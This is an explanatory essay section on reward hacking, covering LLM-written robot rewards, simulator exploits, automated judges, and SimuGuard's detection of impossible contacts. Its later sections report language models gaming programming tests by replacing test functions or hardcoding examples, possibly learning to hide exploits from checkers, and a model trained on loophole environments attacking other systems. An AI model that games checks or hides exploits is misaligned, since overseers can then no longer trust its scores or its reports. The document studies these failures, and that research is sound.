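Every task has a hand-written *reference reward* that is hidden from the language model. Most of the systems use this reward, or a simple success signal, to choose between policies. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and scores rank the clips in the same order.

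| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm opens drawers, pushes objects and so on) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies run, swim or balance) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

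The raters' marks correlate weakly with the benchmark scores in both the care tasks and the humanoid tasks, but for opposite reasons. In the care tasks, the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right spot, so they gave higher marks than the benchmark, which measured contact directly. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark rewarded upright bodies for moving forwards, even when the raters could easily see that the motion didn't look like walking.

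Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. High-scoring policies flailed their limbs frantically. To check whether the training algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. The reference reward itself therefore gives high scores to strange motion. It already favoured small control effort, much as a torque penalty does, but this did not prevent the flailing.

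A policy for scratching an itch also scored well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That reward included terms for contact force and control effort. Bhamidipaty and colleagues don't explain why these terms didn't prevent such a large force, but a brief peak in force may hardly change the total reward, as with the joint limits that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's early policies reached. A separate Assistax reward, which represents human preferences, gave the policy a low score.

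These cases are mainly evidence of faulty rewards rather than faulty physics. A real humanoid might be able to hop backwards, and nobody tried the policies on hardware. The force on the arm may be partly a simulator error, since robot arms that work beside people usually can't push nearly that hard. A collision can produce a short peak, though. *Physics-Blind Reward Hacking*, a student project at Stanford, likewise found that rewards written by a language model can closely match the designer's aim and still produce unsafe policies for robot arms.

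The human ratings also have limits. Both raters were study authors and knew its purpose. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for natural movement. Their judgment of the humanoids is more reliable than these correlations suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all of them.

Ordinary penalties might well have stopped the flailing, because designers can see it and know what to penalize. The instructions to the language model usually described the goal but not how the robot should move, whereas DrEureka's safety instructions specified smooth, upright motion. A dangerous force that looks like gentle contact on video is harder to deal with, because designers may not know they need another penalty.

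### Automated judges

Designers could use an AI model instead of people to judge the clips, but current models are unreliable. In the BIRD study, the AI judge's ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's ratings. For the best policies, the AI judge's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. Li, Luo and colleagues report that the best of 13 AI judges had an accuracy of 0.77 in judging whether robot arms had succeeded, where guessing would give 0.5.

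Repeated search makes such mistakes more serious. Suppose that all 40 policies in a search rely on some exploit, and that a judge wrongly approves each one with a probability of 5%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one policy gets through is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The search then keeps the policy that the judge got wrong. Even a judge that catches 95% of exploits can therefore approve an exploit in most searches. Training in simulation has the same weakness, because it selects policies that score higher in the simulator than they should.

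An AI judge can also receive poor evidence. In the BIRD study, some camera angles hid the outcome of the task, and the judge scored those clips anyway. The researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves, and they then re-rendered them from better angles.

### Floating solar panels

Exploits also appear when a computer searches for designs instead of policies. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more sunlight than flat ones. A language model wrote and revised programs that placed triangular panels in a box above a flat roof. Every six minutes through one simulated June day in Boston, a simulator traced rays from points on each panel towards the sun to find which points were in shadow. A design's score was the energy it collected that day.

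The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The simulator calculated light and shadow without checking whether anything held the panels up. Nobody had written down a rule that panels need support, perhaps because human designers take it for granted. A program now enforces this rule by starting from the panels that touch the ground and moving to any panel that shares a corner with one it has already reached. A design with unreached panels receives a heavy penalty.

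Once floating panels were barred, the search exploited the ray tracer. It stacked panels less than a millimetre apart, where the numerical check for solid surfaces sometimes failed, so light passed through one panel and was counted again on the next. The search also placed panels outside the permitted box to avoid shadows. Penalties for overlapping panels and a stricter boundary check eliminated these designs.

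Brenner and colleagues organized the repairs as a loop:

1. The search proposes designs.
2. The simulator scores them.
3. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, and a human expert look for designs that break the laws of physics.
4. The agent changes the scoring rule or the simulator to exclude those designs.
5. A new search begins.

They say they used Antigravity to find the violations and suggest repairs, and they specifically credit it with identifying the floating panels. But the human expert also examined the designs, so the study doesn't show whether the agent could have checked them alone.

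The researchers thought the repairs had eliminated the exploits. In the repaired simulator, the best new design with the same panel area as the open cube, an earlier human design, collected 2.9% more energy than the cube. But an error of about 3% in the new design's favour would erase that lead, and the simulator ignores diffuse light from the sky and follows each reflected ray for only one bounce. The researchers didn't check the result by building the design.

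The search also missed some good designs. Its best result with a limit of 20 times the roof's area was slightly worse than with a limit of five times, although the looser limit should also allow the smaller structure. A more thorough search might have found better designs or further exploits.

### Detecting impossible contacts

Instead of listing exploits, designers can look for motion that breaks a general physical law. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a program that flags any object that suddenly moves faster than the robot or gravity could make it move.

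In one simulated test, a robot arm put a can into a basket and let go. Within one time step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The jump happened between two camera frames, so the video shows the can in flight but not what launched it.

SimuGuard records every time step and flags an object that meets all of these conditions:

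- It was in contact with something during the previous 40 milliseconds, its velocity changes by at least 0.35 metres a second in one step, and it then travels at least 4 centimetres.
- Its peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2gh), the speed it would gain by falling through its drop in height h, where g is gravitational acceleration. After a 10-centimetre drop, the threshold is 2.1 metres a second.
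- Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of any object through which the robot could have pushed it.

The program can also replay an episode exactly, with one setting changed. Zhou and colleagues used this to reduce the speed at which the simulator separates overlapping objects. They examined five tasks with thin-walled containers, using a robot-control model called LingBot-VA. Of the model's 44 failures, 40 contained an impossible movement, and 21 of those 40 became successes when replayed with slower separation. The error had also helped the robot in some episodes, since 10 of the 19 successes with an impossible movement became failures when replayed this way. For example, a can that flew out of the basket in the unmodified simulator sometimes landed back in it.

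These were simulator errors, not learned exploits, since the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. But a policy that learned by trial and error in this simulator would earn reward for every lucky landing and might learn to cause more of them, which would turn the errors into exploits.

Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a rounding rule in PhysX, the physics engine. When it computed distances, PhysX treated a triangle as having no area if

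|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its sides, in metres. The rule applies to any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, and small pieces of a thin wall fall below that size. PhysX then reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that weren't touching, and removed it in a single step. Moving an object 2.15 centimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres a second.

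With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89, with no impossible movements. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The repaired engine ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot, whereas the original engine had put a different model first.

Hardly any designer would have put this rounding rule on a list of possible exploits. SimuGuard caught its effects without such a list, but only because they involved sudden motion at a contact. Detecting objects that stuck to an open gripper required a separate rule. An error that builds up smoothly, such as the excess thrust in the robotic fish's simulator, would not trigger the detector.

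The method also depends on people to check its results. Five robotics engineers agreed that 37 of 40 flagged clips from the basket task were physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real errors.

Another approach is to let an AI agent attack the simulator before training begins. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, by Li, Luo and colleagues, AI agents build simulations and a separate agent tries to break them using only commands that the robot could send. This agent found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. In a task to fillet a fish, a model put the whole uncut fish in the pan, assuming that the scoring program checked only the fish's position, but the program checked more than that and gave no reward. Such attacks show that defects are common in newly built simulations, but not how many remain after repairs.

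### Language models that learn to program

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by unintended means, and language models do it when they learn to program by reinforcement learning. The motivation for *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), though not one of its results, is that closing loopholes gets harder as training environments grow more complex. The researchers left two known loopholes in a set of programming exercises. A model could replace the function that tested its program, or write a program that handled only the examples it had been shown. They recorded 325 training runs with small models. From a few runs that needed little computation, they could predict when at least half of a model's attempts would use a loophole, with a typical error of 11%. Using these predictions to order the exercises nearly doubled the time before that point. The method delays exploitation but doesn't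 prevent it, and it relies on a detector that the researchers wrote for loopholes they already knew about.

The basic mechanism is the same as with robots. Training exploits gaps between the score and what the designers want, and the designers end up repairing one exploit after another.

The comparison with programming tasks is weaker for remedies. A robot's motors obey the same physics in every task, so a corrected torque limit protects all later policies for that robot. Each programming task has its own files, tests and permissions, so repairing one may not help with the next. Many robot exploits are also faster or more violent than useful motion, so a filter or frequency limit can remove them without anyone identifying each one. A false solution to a programming exercise need not differ from a real one in such a simple way.

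Robot policies also face a final test on hardware, which simulator errors cannot influence. Hidden tests provide a similar check for programs, but only if they are well written.

Deng and colleagues warn that penalizing detected exploits can teach a language model to hide them. Robots can do something similar, such as making tiny hops with a foot to avoid a slip penalty. But a language model has more ways to mislead the people and other models that check its work, because they read text it writes.

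### Can designers contain exploits in general?

One position is that designers can deal with exploits they cannot list in advance by finding and repairing faults as they appear. Work on walking robots considerably supports this. Designers have measured motors, filtered commands and corrected rewards until policies worked on several different machines, without a complete theory of what could go wrong.

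The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes a similar argument about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his comparison with aviation safety, in which engineers fix particular faults and have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. He adds that researchers won't find anything deep without contact with the systems. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* makes the less optimistic prediction that reward hacking will get worse, but it also argues that researchers will have many real cases to learn from, which should make progress easier than in other areas of alignment. Neither text uses robots as evidence, but cases like the broken cart wheels and the broken ankle gear fit the pattern, because each failure showed the designers what to limit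 next.

The opposing view is that repair works only where designers can check the result. Li, Luo and colleagues argue that AI systems can now write robot programs easily, and that progress is increasingly limited by a lack of trustworthy evidence of what those programs do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that more capable language models will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless designers include naturalness in the objective or the feedback.

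The roboticist Sergey Levine raises a related doubt about simulation in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. According to readers' summaries, a more capable model is better at telling simulated data from real data, so less of what it learns in simulation carries over, and hiding the differences makes the model weaker. If that is right, restricting what a policy can do or sense may reduce performance more as policies improve. One reader replied that varied simulators might reduce the problem, and that simulators could improve faster than the models do. The essay supports this position only indirectly, because it discusses how well learning carries over rather than exploits.

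The AI company Anthropic has tried repairing training environments on a large scale, and its experience offers some support to both sides. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, reward hacks and faulty settings were appearing in the company's environments faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic stopped changing the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and returned those to use only after repairing them. It suspects that this work prevented more serious misbehaviour. As a test, it trained a model on 80 environments with known loopholes. That model attacked other computer systems in simulated scenarios, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. But human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. In a later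 account, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Success with walking robots can't settle this dispute, because both sides would expect it. The harder cases suggest that whether designers can check a result depends partly on what they measure. Viewers could not judge the force on the patient's arm from a video, but the simulator had recorded it, and a force sensor in a dummy arm would do the same in a real trial. A record of every time step clearly showed the can's sudden jump, which happened between camera frames. These exploits were reported only because someone eventually looked at the right quantity, so published cases can't show how many others went unnoticed.
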